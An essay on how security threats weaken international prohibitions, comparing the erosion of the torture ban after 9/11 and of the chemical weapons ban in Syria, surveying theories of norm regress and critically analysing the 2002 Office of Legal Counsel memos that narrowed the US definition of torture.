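# How security threats weaken international prohibitions: torture after 9/11 and chemical weapons in Syria

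## The bans on torture and chemical weapons before 2001

Norm regress is the weakening of an established norm through open breach, narrowed meaning or lost belief in it. The term comes from international relations, where a norm is a shared standard of how states or officials ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. Two cases from this century have raised the question of how regress happens. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States authorised harsh interrogation of suspected terrorists, which *Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) describes as a policy of torture. From late 2012, the Syrian government attacked opposition areas with poison gas. Scholars still disagree on whether the ban on torture or the ban on chemical weapons has weakened lastingly.

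Both governments acted under security pressure, meaning a government's belief that its people, its war effort or its own survival is in danger. The term applies even if the government has misjudged the danger.

The protection of ambassadors is a norm. A host government may expel a foreign envoy it detests, but it does not imprison him. A taboo is a norm so strong that people normally do not consider breaking it. Cannibalism is a taboo because a family short of food in winter does not think of eating the neighbours. Once officials begin to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of a forbidden act, it is no longer taboo, even if the norm against it survives.

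### The ban on torture

Governments condemned torture in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 but did not define it in a worldwide treaty until the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984). Under Article 1, torture is the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, for a purpose such as getting information or a confession, punishing, intimidating or discriminating. A public official must also inflict the pain, instigate it, or consent or acquiesce to it. A detective who inflicts severe pain on a suspect to get a name commits torture, as does a prison governor who lets a gang of inmates do it for him. A kidnapper who hurts a hostage for ransom, with no official involved, commits a grave crime but not torture under this definition. The definition also excludes pain that arises only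 from a lawful punishment.

Whether treatment counts as torture depends largely on whether the pain or suffering is "severe", and the treaty gives no way to measure severity. William d'Ambruoso (2016), in *The Persistence of Torture*, a study of American interrogation in small wars, observes that nobody can specify how many hours of forced standing amount to torture. Article 16 also obliges states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture. But the treaty's bar on emergency excuses mentions only torture, so states can more easily cite an emergency to justify milder methods. US government lawyers would later work on this distinction between torture and lesser mistreatment.

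Under Article 2 of the Convention against Torture, a government cannot justify torture by war, the threat of war, internal political instability or any other public emergency, and a torturer cannot justify it by a superior's order. Lawyers call such a rule non-derogable, meaning that it allows no exception even in an emergency. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a general human rights treaty, a government in an emergency may suspend most rights, such as freedom of assembly, but not a short list that includes the ban on torture. By 2000, Schmidt and Sikkink report, 147 countries had ratified the covenant and none had specifically rejected this feature of the ban. The drafters of both treaties foresaw that governments might cite security threats to justify torture, and ruled out that justification.

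The prohibition on torture also binds states that never signed either treaty. Most jurists count it as *jus cogens*, a rule of international law that no state may opt out of. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took this view in December 1998 in *The Prosecutor v. Anto Furundzija*. The International Court of Justice did the same in 2012 in *Belgium v. Senegal*, which the International Crimes Database summarises.

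The means of enforcement are modest by comparison. Each party must make torture a crime, and must either extradite a suspected torturer found on its territory or hand the case to its own prosecutors. A Committee against Torture, made up of ten elected experts, can criticise governments but cannot punish them. It reviews reports that governments must submit every four years, and it can open a confidential inquiry into systematic torture unless the state refused that power when it joined.

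More than 120 countries had ratified the convention by 2000, almost two-thirds of them in the 1990s. The United Nations Treaty Collection now lists 176 parties. Schmidt and Sikkink find that only seven early ratifiers attached conditions that could seriously undermine the treaty. Five of them, including China, Israel and Saudi Arabia, refused to accept the committee's power of inquiry. The other two, Botswana and the United States, tied the treaty's terms to their own constitutions.

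### The American position up to 2001

American diplomats had helped to draft the convention and had pressed for more precise and enforceable wording. The administration of George H. W. Bush sent it to the Senate in 1990, senators of both parties backed it, and the United States ratified it in October 1994 with several conditions. One reservation limited "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment" to what the Fifth, Eighth and Fourteenth Amendments of the US Constitution already forbid. Under a separate "understanding", an act was torture only if the person responsible had "specifically intended" severe pain, a narrower phrase than the treaty's "intentionally inflicted". Mental suffering counted only if it was "prolonged mental harm" from listed causes, including threats of imminent death and mind-altering drugs. The Senate also declared that the main articles were not self-executing, so American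 courts could not apply them without a law from Congress.

*Reservations and Declarations*, a compilation of states' treaty statements, includes objections that Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden lodged in February 1996 against the US reservation on cruel treatment. The Dutch government added that the US understanding on torture appeared to restrict the definition in Article 1, but it considered American obligations unchanged. None of the three suggested that the United States was preparing to torture anyone, and nothing in its public position at the time indicated that it was.

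Congress made torture a federal felony only when it was committed outside the country. At home, the government relied on laws against ordinary crimes such as assault and murder. Its first report to the committee, dated 15 October 1999 and issued as the U.S. Department of State's *Initial reports of States parties due in 1995* (2000), stated that "No exceptional circumstances may be invoked as a justification of torture." The report added that US law had no provision allowing torture in a public emergency or on a superior's orders. It also acknowledged police brutality, deaths in custody and sexual abuse of prisoners, and cited the 1991 beating of Rodney King by Los Angeles police, but said torture occurred only in "aberrational situations and never as a matter of policy".

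In May 2000, the UN Committee against Torture replied to the United States in its *Conclusions and Recommendations of the Committee against Torture* (2000). It thanked the delegation for its report, which was almost five years late, and praised the country's legal protections. It also asked the United States to pass a federal crime of torture that matched Article 1 of the Convention against Torture and to withdraw its reservations and understandings, but the United States kept them.

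American practice had been worse than the 1999 report acknowledged. D'Ambruoso traces torture by Americans through the whole century. In the Philippine-American War of 1899 to 1902, officers condoned and taught the "water cure", a form of water torture. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tested drugs and hypnosis as means of control, and its 1963 KUBARK interrogation manual covered sensory deprivation and forced standing. CIA interrogators then used such methods in Vietnam. Schmidt and Sikkink find little dispute in the United States over the norm against torture before 2001, and no senior policymaker who openly condoned torture before 2002. The two accounts are compatible because D'Ambruoso describes what Americans did, while Schmidt and Sikkink describe what officials were willing to defend.

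### The ban on chemical weapons

In 1899, before any army had made poison gas a standard weapon, delegates at The Hague renounced shells that spread asphyxiating gases. Richard Price argues in *The World's Red Line* (2013) that they agreed easily because nobody yet had such a weapon to give up. The agreement failed in the First World War. On 22 April 1915, German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the European Union's security studies institute (EUISS). The other major armies then used gas too. In *At Stake in Syria*, Stewart Patrick puts the war's total at nearly 125,000 tons of chemical agents, with 100,000 soldiers killed and another million disabled or permanently wounded.

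Public outrage led to the Geneva Protocol of June 1925, whose parties accepted a ban on the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and extended it to bacteriological weapons (NTI, *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, 1925). The ban applied only between the parties. As UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, notes, states could still develop, make and stockpile gas, and many reserved the right to use it against outsiders or in retaliation. For those states, the Protocol amounted to a promise not to gas another party first. Because it covered only use "in war" and "as between themselves", it also did not prohibit a government from gassing its own citizens.

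The promise grew into a stronger prohibition, which Price attributes more to the rarity of gas attacks than to a natural horror of gas. Opinion after 1918 was divided, and in 1926 the American Legion, the veterans' organisation, declared gas among the most humane weapons of war. But civilians never got used to gas as they did to bombing, so it stayed strange and frightening. In the Second World War, fear of retaliation largely held Hitler back from using gas on the battlefield, but his restraint still became a precedent. American senators in the 1980s remarked that even Hitler had not done it. Price argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why states held back, because in scores of wars a state with chemical weapons did not use them against an enemy that had none.

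The exceptions included Japan, which gassed Chinese cities and positions during its war there, and Egypt, which used gas in Yemen in the 1960s. The worst breach was Iraq's use of gas in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, on a scale that no war had seen since 1918. It was also the first war in which nerve agents, which overstimulate muscles and glands until the victim can no longer breathe, were used on the battlefield. Iraqi forces also gassed Kurds inside Iraq, most notoriously at the town of Halabja in March 1988. The EUISS brief counts the war as a major breach of the Protocol that other states proved unable to investigate or answer. Price adds that the Reagan administration largely played it down. The war had two lasting results. In 1987 the United Nations gave its Secretary-General a mechanism for investigating alleged chemical attacks at a member state's request, and negotiators who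 had made slow progress on a fuller treaty since the 1970s began to work with more urgency.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997, closes the gaps in the Protocol. Its parties undertake never to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, including in retaliation or civil war. They must also declare and destroy their stocks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, supervises the destruction and inspects chemical plants. Eight states eventually declared more than 72,000 tonnes of agent, and the OPCW certified the last of it destroyed in July 2023. Syria stayed outside the treaty until October 2013. Price explains that Middle Eastern holdouts claimed a right to their own deterrent as long as Israel kept its suspected nuclear arsenal.

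The CWC defines a chemical weapon by its purpose rather than by a list of forbidden substances, which matters a good deal for Syria. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit the purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. Under this rule, which specialists call the general purpose criterion, police may use tear gas on a riot, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

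Chlorine is the hardest case in practice, though the law on it is clear. Water companies disinfect with it and factories use it in bulk. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on a disarmament researcher's blog, puts world output above 55 million tonnes a year, far too much for anyone to inspect. The negotiators also did not expect an army to return to a weapon of 1915, so they left chlorine off the treaty's three schedules, the lists of chemicals that firms and governments must report and open to inspection. But the schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is. A cylinder of chlorine is legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when a helicopter crew drops it on a town to choke people.

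### Strong norms and frequent breach

By 2000 the two bans were strong in different ways. States constantly broke the torture ban but almost never disputed it. Schmidt and Sikkink rate the norm as "somewhat robust" at that date, and find that many countries that had ratified the convention kept torturing, with few institutions to stop them. The ban still affected their methods. D'Ambruoso cites Darius Rejali's finding that monitoring at home and abroad pushed liberal states towards "stealth" methods that leave no marks. Officials who hide torture this way expect condemnation if it comes out, which is some evidence that the norm still mattered, even though it did not protect the prisoners.

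The use of gas was closer to a taboo than torture was. Few states used gas at all, so each use stood out. Price argues that violations of such a norm become routine unless somebody upholds it when a state breaks it. Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s fits this argument poorly, because hardly anyone upheld the norm, yet about 25 years passed before another major deadly gas attack in an armed conflict. The CWC may explain part of that gap, and so may the fact that chemical weapons had by then become a mark of a pariah state. Counting violations alone is a poor way to measure a norm's strength, and scholars also look at whether states still believe in the rule, how they react when someone breaks it and what they have done to put it into effect.

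## How scholars explain the weakening of a norm

For most of the 1990s, political scientists who studied norms wanted to know how new ones spread. Many still start from the "life cycle" that Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) proposed in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. In the emergence stage, norm entrepreneurs, meaning people who campaign for a new norm, win over governments. Henry Dunant, who helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Once about a third of states have accepted a norm, it reaches a tipping point. A cascade follows, in which governments adopt the norm to fit in with other governments, even without pressure at home. For example, twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next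 twenty years. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

The model stops there. Finnemore and Sikkink did not claim that every norm completes the cycle, and they expected established norms to face competition from new ones. But they did not explain how people begin to doubt a norm they had taken for granted, or how a government comes to break one it helped to write. Their method still helps with that problem, because they did not judge a norm's strength by behaviour alone. In the 1990s the United States kept landmines in South Korea and repeatedly explained why it had to. They took these explanations as evidence that Washington recognised the emerging ban, since without the norm it would have had no need to explain itself.

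### Running the cycle backwards

*Norm regress*, McKeown's 2007 thesis, which he followed with an article in 2009, adds an account of how norms weaken. It examines the United States after 11 September 2001 and focuses on norm revisionists, people who work to weaken or rewrite an established norm. McKeown argues that senior members of the Bush administration used the methods of norm entrepreneurs, who promote new norms, to undermine an existing one. These officials described torture as a necessary tool in the War on Terror, Americans came to accept it as useful and permissible, and the norm entered a crisis of legitimacy inside the country. Further torture by liberal states could then spread the crisis abroad. McKeown compares the revisionists' methods with those of the campaign to ban landmines, except that the revisionists recast a humanitarian question as a security one. He also argues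 that a public challenge always weakens a norm, even if its defenders later repair much of the damage.

If McKeown is right, American opinion should have followed the officials' arguments and not only the shock of the attacks. Foreign governments should also have become slower to condemn torture once the United States had defended it. The political scientist Charli Carpenter discussed his article in *death to norms* (2012), on the blog Duck of Minerva. She thought the reaction of other states was a better indicator than the apathy of the American public, which McKeown had relied on, and found that evidence missing. She also asked why misconduct by a respected state should damage the norm and not just the state's reputation. Still, she took his main idea seriously. If openly claiming a right to violate a norm harms it more than a hidden breach does, she reasoned, then activists who pressed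 the Obama administration to spell out its policy on killing terrorism suspects might have been hurting their own cause.

### Breach, reinterpretation and open attack

In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn put less weight on persuasion and more on power. They compared six cases of successful challenge. Challengers contested a norm by breaking it if it had no international organisation or negotiating system around it, and often tried to negotiate a change if it did. Their prospects depended on whether they were stronger than the norm's defenders. If they were, the outcome depended on how precise the norm was and whether the norms around it were also changing. A precise norm dies if the surrounding norms are changing, because it leaves no room for a milder reading, while a vague norm survives in a narrower form if the surrounding norms are stable.

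The torture ban is precise in barring emergency exceptions but vague in using the word "severe" to define torture. By Panke and Petersohn's reasoning, a government that wants an emergency exception has to defy the rule outright, while one that disputes what counts as severe can narrow the rule and still claim to obey it. A weakness of their account is that it can become circular. Unless researchers measure the challengers' strength before looking at the outcome, the only evidence that the challengers were stronger is that the norm died.

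Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2013) that whether a dispute weakens a norm depends mostly on what the dispute is about. In applicatory contestation, the parties accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a case or what it requires there. In validity contestation, which the 2013 paper calls "justificatory", they disagree about whether the norm is right or binding at all. Disputes over application are normal, because people who draft a rule cannot foresee every situation, and such disputes often make the rule clearer.

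Their example is the responsibility to protect (R2P). Governments agreed in 2005 that each state must protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, and that other states should step in if it fails. When a tropical storm struck Myanmar and the military government refused foreign help, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked R2P. Other governments disagreed, and the dispute made clear that R2P does not cover natural disasters unless the government is responsible for massive harm to its people.

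The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to ban commercial whaling, and by the end of the decade nobody was whaling commercially. The argument later moved from how to apply the ban to whether it was justified, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann see as a growing threat to the norm. In their view, a norm erodes when breaches become common and other states stop calling them breaches. This is most likely when challengers move from disputing how the norm applies to disputing whether it is valid, or when the dispute never ends.

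A decade later, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) tested the idea at book length in *International Norm Disputes*. Their cases included the torture ban, the responsibility to protect, whaling, the duty to prosecute under the International Criminal Court, and two historical norms. They found that norms tended to weaken when challengers denied their core claims, and to stay robust when challengers disputed only their application and the dispute did not become permanent. In the contemporary cases, perceptions of whether international institutions were procedurally fair drove the shift to denying a norm's core claims. In the historical cases, the relative power of the challengers mattered.

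Chafetz and Pozen (2018) argue in *How Constitutional Norms Break Down* that the unwritten norms of American government are destabilized less by politicians who deny them outright than by officials who "decompose" them. These officials interpret and apply a norm in ways that they present as compliance but that weaken its restraint on them. This is a reason to doubt that a norm is safe as long as officials claim to follow it. The argument does not automatically apply to treaties, which are written down and have foreign parties who can object, but lawyers can also reinterpret a treaty's definitions in this way.

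The torture ban also fits the two categories badly. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann suggest that American torture might even strengthen the ban if the United States justified it as a valid exemption or if other states condemned it. Condemnation could well strengthen the ban, but the argument about exemptions is harder to accept because the ban is non-derogable. An official who claims an exemption is attacking the rule while appearing to apply it, which Schmidt and Sikkink call covert validity contestation.

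Disputes over how a norm applies can also end without settling anything. Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, distinguishes the norm a state cites to justify itself from the conduct it says the norm allows or requires. If states agree on both, they clarify the norm. If they agree on the norm but not on the conduct, they only recognise it. If they agree on the conduct but cite different norms, they neglect the norm in question, and if they agree on neither, they reach an impasse. Governments that all profess the ban on torture but disagree about whether near-drowning counts as torture have only recognised the ban.

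### Why a democracy may lose a norm

Christopher Kutz, a legal scholar at Berkeley, looks at how officials deliberate. In *How Norms Die* (2014), he observes that a hungry person passing a market stall does not usually weigh the benefits of stealing an apple against the risks, because the idea does not come up. He uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's term "filter" for norms that keep options out of deliberation in this way, as taboos do.

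Kutz describes the death of a norm as the gradual loss of this filter. Officials begin to discuss options that were always physically possible but that nobody had raised. They stop talking about what is forbidden and start weighing advantages and disadvantages. Then they treat the norm and the courts that enforce it mainly as obstacles to get around, and eventually nobody mentions the norm. Kutz gives the example of Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of State, who in 1929 closed the office that deciphered foreign embassies' messages because "Gentlemen do not read each other's mail." The government soon resumed reading the messages and tried not to get caught. Researchers need memos, minutes and testimony to trace such a decline, since public statements may not change until late.

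Kutz thinks that democracies acquire norms against state violence easily but have trouble keeping them. Professionals at some distance from politics, such as military interrogators, FBI agents and military lawyers, hold these norms most firmly. They learned the prohibition in training, take pride in getting information without torture, and expect to act consistently over time. But they work under elected leaders who fear what voters will do after the next attack. After 11 September, Kutz argues, those leaders adopted a "utilitarianism of fear". They considered every method, weighing the American lives it might save against the foreign lives it might take. If the feared attack was catastrophic enough, even a tiny chance of it outweighed every objection.

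Kutz argues against the view that the norm had always contained an unspoken exception for extreme danger, which the attacks merely triggered. He says that military and FBI trainers taught the prohibition as absolute, and that policymakers who thought otherwise did not say so in public before the attacks.

*How Norms Die: A Response* (2014), a critic's reply to Kutz on the website of the journal that published him, argues that the norm had never been strong. The United States felt safe in the 1990s, so nobody thought torture was needed or proposed it. On this view, restraint in war depends on reciprocity. Governments abandon it when they believe they are fighting to the death or when the enemy does not observe it, and both conditions held in the conflict with al-Qaeda. The critic also rejects the argument about democracy, arguing that authoritarian governments routinely torture their political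 opponents at home and democracies hardly ever do.

Kutz is writing about how states lose a norm, not about which states torture most, so that objection does not quite apply to him. But his evidence comes mainly from one country. To show that democracy makes such norms fragile, he would need to find an autocracy that had internalised the ban, suffered a comparable attack and kept the ban anyway. Price notes many wars in which states did not gas enemies who had no gas of their own, which is hard to explain by reciprocity.

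### Who holds the advantage

All these accounts involve people who challenge a norm and people who defend it. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, arranges them by how much change they want. An entrepreneur wants a new norm. A competitor entrepreneur agrees that something must change but prefers a different version, as Brazil did in 2011 when it proposed refinements to the Responsibility to Protect (R2P). A creative resister gives up a little to keep most of the existing order. After the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, accounting firms and credit rating agencies promoted religious and environmental investments, and market-based regulation survived largely intact. An antipreneur defends the existing norm and makes no concessions.

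Whoever defends an established norm has an advantage over challengers. A challenger has to show both that the norm does harm and that a workable alternative exists, while the defender needs to win only one of those arguments. Most people tolerate a rule that works badly unless it fails catastrophically. Past rulings, vetoes and voting requirements also favour the defender.

The whaling dispute shows how much voting rules matter. Supporters of the 1982 ban needed three-quarters of the votes on the whaling commission, so they recruited new members until the total rose from 17 in 1979 to 39. Japan had been an antipreneur, a defender of the existing norm, but after the ban it needed three-quarters of the votes to overturn it. By 2015 the commission had 89 members, split about evenly between the two sides. Bloomfield estimates that Japan needed about 45 new allies, but it would have needed about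 89 to reach three-quarters of the votes.

Bloomfield uses the same reasoning against Deitelhoff and Zimmermann. A new norm grows stronger as precedents accumulate, so an antipreneur can stunt it by using purely applicatory arguments to prevent its application. China argued this way in 2007, when it asked the Security Council not to invoke R2P over the Darfur region of Sudan while the General Assembly was still discussing the concept.

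In 2001 the ban on torture was the established norm, so the activists and military lawyers who defended it were the antipreneurs, and the officials who attacked it were seeking change. This reverses the roles that readers of this literature tend to imagine, with human rights activists as entrepreneurs and reluctant governments as resisters. Bloomfield cites McKeown's work as a study of Western officials promoting an illiberal norm. "Revisionist" describes such officials better than "entrepreneur", because they wanted to undo or rewrite an existing rule. None of these labels is a moral judgement, and Bloomfield notes that resistance to change can be the enlightened side.

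The defenders lost ground despite their many advantages, partly because those advantages count mainly where a change needs other people's consent. The United States could not have rewritten the Convention against Torture alone, but its government could reinterpret the treaty without asking anyone. The interrogators and military lawyers whom Kutz describes could not veto the reinterpretation. Bloomfield adds that a crisis can give either side an opportunity.

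A revisionist can also pose as a defender of the norm. An official who maintains that the law has always allowed a certain method claims to uphold the existing rule and leaves critics to prove that anything has changed. It is therefore safer to distinguish revisionists from defenders by what the rule would permit if each side won than by how each side describes itself.

### Whether norms die

By the 2010s, scholars had pronounced several security norms dead or dying. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) re-examine four of them: the norms against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm that states must formally declare war. They conclude that none has died. Some norms fall out of use because they have become obsolete, others are replaced, and others survive with a modified scope.

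Percy and Sandholtz argue that the claim that a norm has died rests on two mistakes. The first is to study the norm in isolation, although it belongs to a larger structure. The ban on torture, for example, is closely related to the rules on fair trials and on prisoners of war, which can help to sustain it. The second is to treat compliance as the main sign of strength. Compliance rises and falls, and a norm can survive many violations and recover. Percy and Sandholtz call this resilience, and they think it shows only over long periods. The history of the bans on torture and chemical weapons before 2001 supports them, since each gained legal force despite serious breaches.

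It is less clear what could prove them wrong. They define a norm's death as ceasing "to exist in any form". If a government narrows a ban until it forbids almost nothing, the ban still exists in some form. If another norm takes the ban's place, they count the ban as replaced. If a norm vanishes and returns decades later, they call it resilient, and they set no limit on how long to wait for its return. By their definition, a norm dies only when the whole area of life it regulates disappears, as the etiquette of a royal court disappears with the court.

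Whether a norm appears to have weakened can depend on how its terms are defined, as with the norm against mercenaries. *Reframing the Anti-mercenary norm* (Petersohn, 2014) starts from an older definition of mercenaries as people who fight for pay, whether in attack or defence. Private military companies at first resembled mercenaries, and the companies' advocates set out to change what counted as combat. The companies are now widely seen as legitimate. People who focus on the word "mercenary" will find the norm modified, but those concerned with keeping paid fighters out of war may well call it dead.

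Sandholtz's earlier work on wartime plunder, which Bloomfield retells, describes a clearer case of a norm dying out. For centuries European states considered it acceptable to carry off a conquered country's treasures. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the countries he had robbed demanded theirs back, and Britain argued successfully against plundering France in return. A norm against plunder took hold over the next two centuries. The norm that made plunder acceptable has gone, even though armies still conquer territory.

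A fairer test is whether anyone still has to answer for breaking a rule while the activity it governs continues. States will go on interrogating prisoners. If one of them tortured openly, without denial or excuse, and other governments did not think it worth comment, the ban would be dead by any useful definition, even with the treaty still in force. This is close to the last step in Kutz's sequence.

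By this test, Percy and Sandholtz are right about both bans so far, since Syria denied its gas attacks and American officials denied that their methods were torture. Kutz's view is closer to theirs than his title suggests, because he grants that a norm can lie dormant and revive, and that President Obama arguably revived the torture ban in 2009. The weakness in Percy and Sandholtz's position is that "modification" covers both helpful clarifications and loopholes. A ban can therefore survive in their sense without protecting the prisoners a government has excluded from it.

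### Measuring a norm's strength

Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. In *Theories of norm strength and erosion in international relations*, a review for *The Oxford Handbook of Norms Research in International Relations*, Lesch and Zimmermann (2025) report that some scholars judge a norm by its legal standing and institutions, some by compliance and implementation, and some by what states profess, and that these choices have often led to competing conclusions. They sort explanations for weakening into power and coercion, socialisation and stigma, contestation and crisis, precedent and deviance, and the degree to which law and institutions anchor the norm. They recommend combining these factors and identifying the conditions under which a norm reaches a turning point.

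In *Norms under Challenge*, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2019) combine the main measures of a norm's robustness into one that suits both torture and chemical weapons. They call a norm robust if actors accept it in their statements and let it guide their actions, and they look for evidence in four dimensions.

Concordance is the extent to which states accept the norm in treaties and public statements. The main evidence is ratifications, reservations, votes and speeches. Concordance falls when governments withdraw from a treaty or openly defend the forbidden act. Third-party reactions are what other states and organisations do after a breach, from condemnation to sanctions. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s drew very little reaction.

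Compliance is how far actors obey the norm. Compliance with the ban on torture is hard to measure, because torturers hide their work and better monitoring reveals more cases even if the number of victims stays the same. Implementation means building the norm into laws, training and agencies, through measures such as a criminal statute, an army interrogation manual or the OPCW's inspections. A government can weaken implementation without any public announcement, by changing the legal advice its officials follow.

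The four indicators can move separately, and their differences help to distinguish the theories. If compliance falls while other states protest and the offender makes excuses, the norm may be as resilient as Percy and Sandholtz expect. If officials decompose a norm in the way that Chafetz and Pozen describe, concordance should stay high while implementation weakens, because the officials still profess the norm while rewriting the instructions that put it into practice. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would worry most about silence from third parties, because it may mean that other states no longer regard the act as a breach. But states may also stay silent because they fear the offender or are allied with it, so a researcher has to find out why they said nothing before counting their silence as evidence that the norm has weakened.

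## How US government lawyers redefined torture, 2002–2005

A government can change what its officials may do by changing the legal advice they follow, without passing a law. In the United States, much of that advice comes from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small group of Justice Department lawyers who answer questions from the White House and the agencies. By custom, the executive branch treats their answers as binding unless the Attorney General or the president overrules them. Officials can act on an opinion without showing it to a court or Congress, and if it is secret, nobody outside the executive branch can dispute it.

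An OLC opinion also protects the people who rely on it. The office is part of the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute an official for conduct it had called lawful. The defendant could also cite the opinion as proof of good faith. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office in October 2003, later compared its power to handing out get-out-of-jail-free cards. In July 2002 the CIA's lawyers asked the department's Criminal Division about a promise not to prosecute interrogators. The division's head, Michael Chertoff, refused, but an OLC opinion offered much of the same protection.

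### Al-Qaeda and the Geneva Conventions

OLC's lawyers began with the prisoners' legal status. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, the main treaties on captives in war, forbid torture absolutely. In an opinion of 22 January 2002, Jay Bybee, then the head of OLC, advised that al-Qaeda's members could not be prisoners of war, because al-Qaeda was not a state and had not signed the treaties. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, urged President George W. Bush to apply the Conventions, and Powell's legal adviser, William Taft, disputed OLC's reading. In February Bush sided with OLC and determined that neither al-Qaeda's fighters nor the Taliban's were prisoners of war, and that the Conventions did not protect al-Qaeda's members, as the Office of Legal Counsel (2002) later recorded in a letter to the White House.

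This decision did not make torture legal, although Schmidt and Sikkink note that some people thought it did. The Convention against Torture protects everyone, whether or not they count as lawful soldiers. Congress had put the treaty into effect through the torture statute, a 1994 law under which an American who tortures a prisoner overseas faces up to twenty years in prison, or the death penalty if the prisoner dies. The CIA's interrogators therefore still needed to know what the statute forbade.

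### The general standard of August 2002

The CIA made its request in April 2002, according to *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (Margolis, 2010), a later review of the episode by a senior Justice Department official. American and Pakistani agents had just captured Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA described as one of al-Qaeda's highest-ranking members. OLC replied on 1 August with two opinions, both signed by Bybee, and a letter signed by his deputy, John Yoo, who had done most of the drafting.

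Bybee (2002) set a general standard for interrogation in *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A*, an opinion for the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales. He read the torture statute so narrowly that most harsh methods fell outside it. He then argued that even if a method fell inside it, the statute could not bind interrogators carrying out the president's wartime orders. If a court rejected that too, he argued, interrogators could claim necessity or self-defence. A prosecutor would have had to defeat all of these arguments to win a conviction.

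The statute covers acts "specifically intended" to cause severe physical or mental pain or suffering, but it does not define severe physical pain. Bybee consulted dictionaries and took the term to mean pain that is hard to endure. He then searched federal law for the phrase "severe pain" and found it in health benefits statutes that define a medical emergency. Under those statutes, a patient has an emergency if his symptoms, which may include severe pain, would lead a sensible layperson to expect serious harm to his health, bodily functions or an organ without prompt treatment. Bybee concluded from this that pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of "serious physical injury, such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death".

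The health statutes treat severe pain as a warning sign of a medical emergency, which does not mean that pain is severe only in an emergency, as Bybee inferred. A man with crushing chest pain should go to hospital because he may be having a heart attack, but pain can be severe without a cause that serious. Kidney stones, for example, are severely painful but rarely life-threatening, and kidneys can fail with little pain. Bybee also replaced the statutes' "serious dysfunction" of an organ and "serious jeopardy" to health with the harsher terms organ failure and death. Under this test, the stealth methods that liberal states had come to prefer were the most likely to escape being classed as torture.

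Bybee had better support for the narrower claim that torture is an extreme form of mistreatment. The treaty requires criminal penalties for torture but not for lesser mistreatment. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British methods in Northern Ireland, including hooding, forced standing and loss of sleep, were inhuman but not torture. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on shaking, painful seating and similar methods without expressly calling them torture. Although both courts had found the methods unlawful, Bybee used their judgments to show how much an American interrogator could do without committing torture.

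His reading of intent also favoured interrogators. Bybee took the word "specifically", which came from the American understanding of 1994, to mean that severe pain must be the defendant's "precise objective". He borrowed a Supreme Court example in which a man robs a bank and then dawdles because he hopes to be arrested and treated for alcoholism. The man knowingly takes the money but does not intend to keep it. Likewise, Bybee argued, an interrogator who knows that severe pain is certain to follow lacks the required intent if causing it is not his aim. He also considered an honest belief that a method would not cause such pain to be a defence, even if the belief was unreasonable.

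Bybee conceded that a jury would probably infer intent from knowledge, so the theory might not protect a defendant at trial. It still suited interrogators better than almost anyone else, because they usually want information rather than pain for its own sake. The treaty lists getting information among the purposes that make inflicting severe pain torture, but under Bybee's reading an interrogator could cite that purpose as a sign that pain was not his objective.

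The statute also copies the understanding's definition of mental suffering, which requires "prolonged mental harm" from one of four listed causes, among them a threat of imminent death. Bybee read the list as complete, so harm from any other cause did not count. He took "prolonged" to mean lasting for months or even years, as post-traumatic stress disorder can. He also said the interrogator must intend the lasting harm, not only the threat that caused it. Bybee called good faith "a complete defense" and said an interrogator could show it by reading the professional literature or consulting experts.

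The section on the president's powers went further, because its argument applied however painful a method was. Bybee argued that the Constitution makes the president alone responsible for conducting war, and that this includes questioning captured enemies. In his view, Congress could no more interfere with such interrogations than "dictate strategic or tactical decisions on the battlefield". He therefore concluded that the torture statute did not apply to interrogations the president had ordered in the war against al-Qaeda. If it did apply, he wrote, it would be unconstitutional and the Justice Department could not enforce it.

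Bybee's argument implied that no act of Congress could restrain a president who ordered torture in wartime. This is hard to sustain, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces and for captures in war. Bybee also left out the leading precedent on the president's power when Congress has legislated against him, the 1952 Supreme Court decision that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to keep up production during the Korean War. Article 2 of the Convention against Torture lists war first among the emergencies that cannot justify torture.

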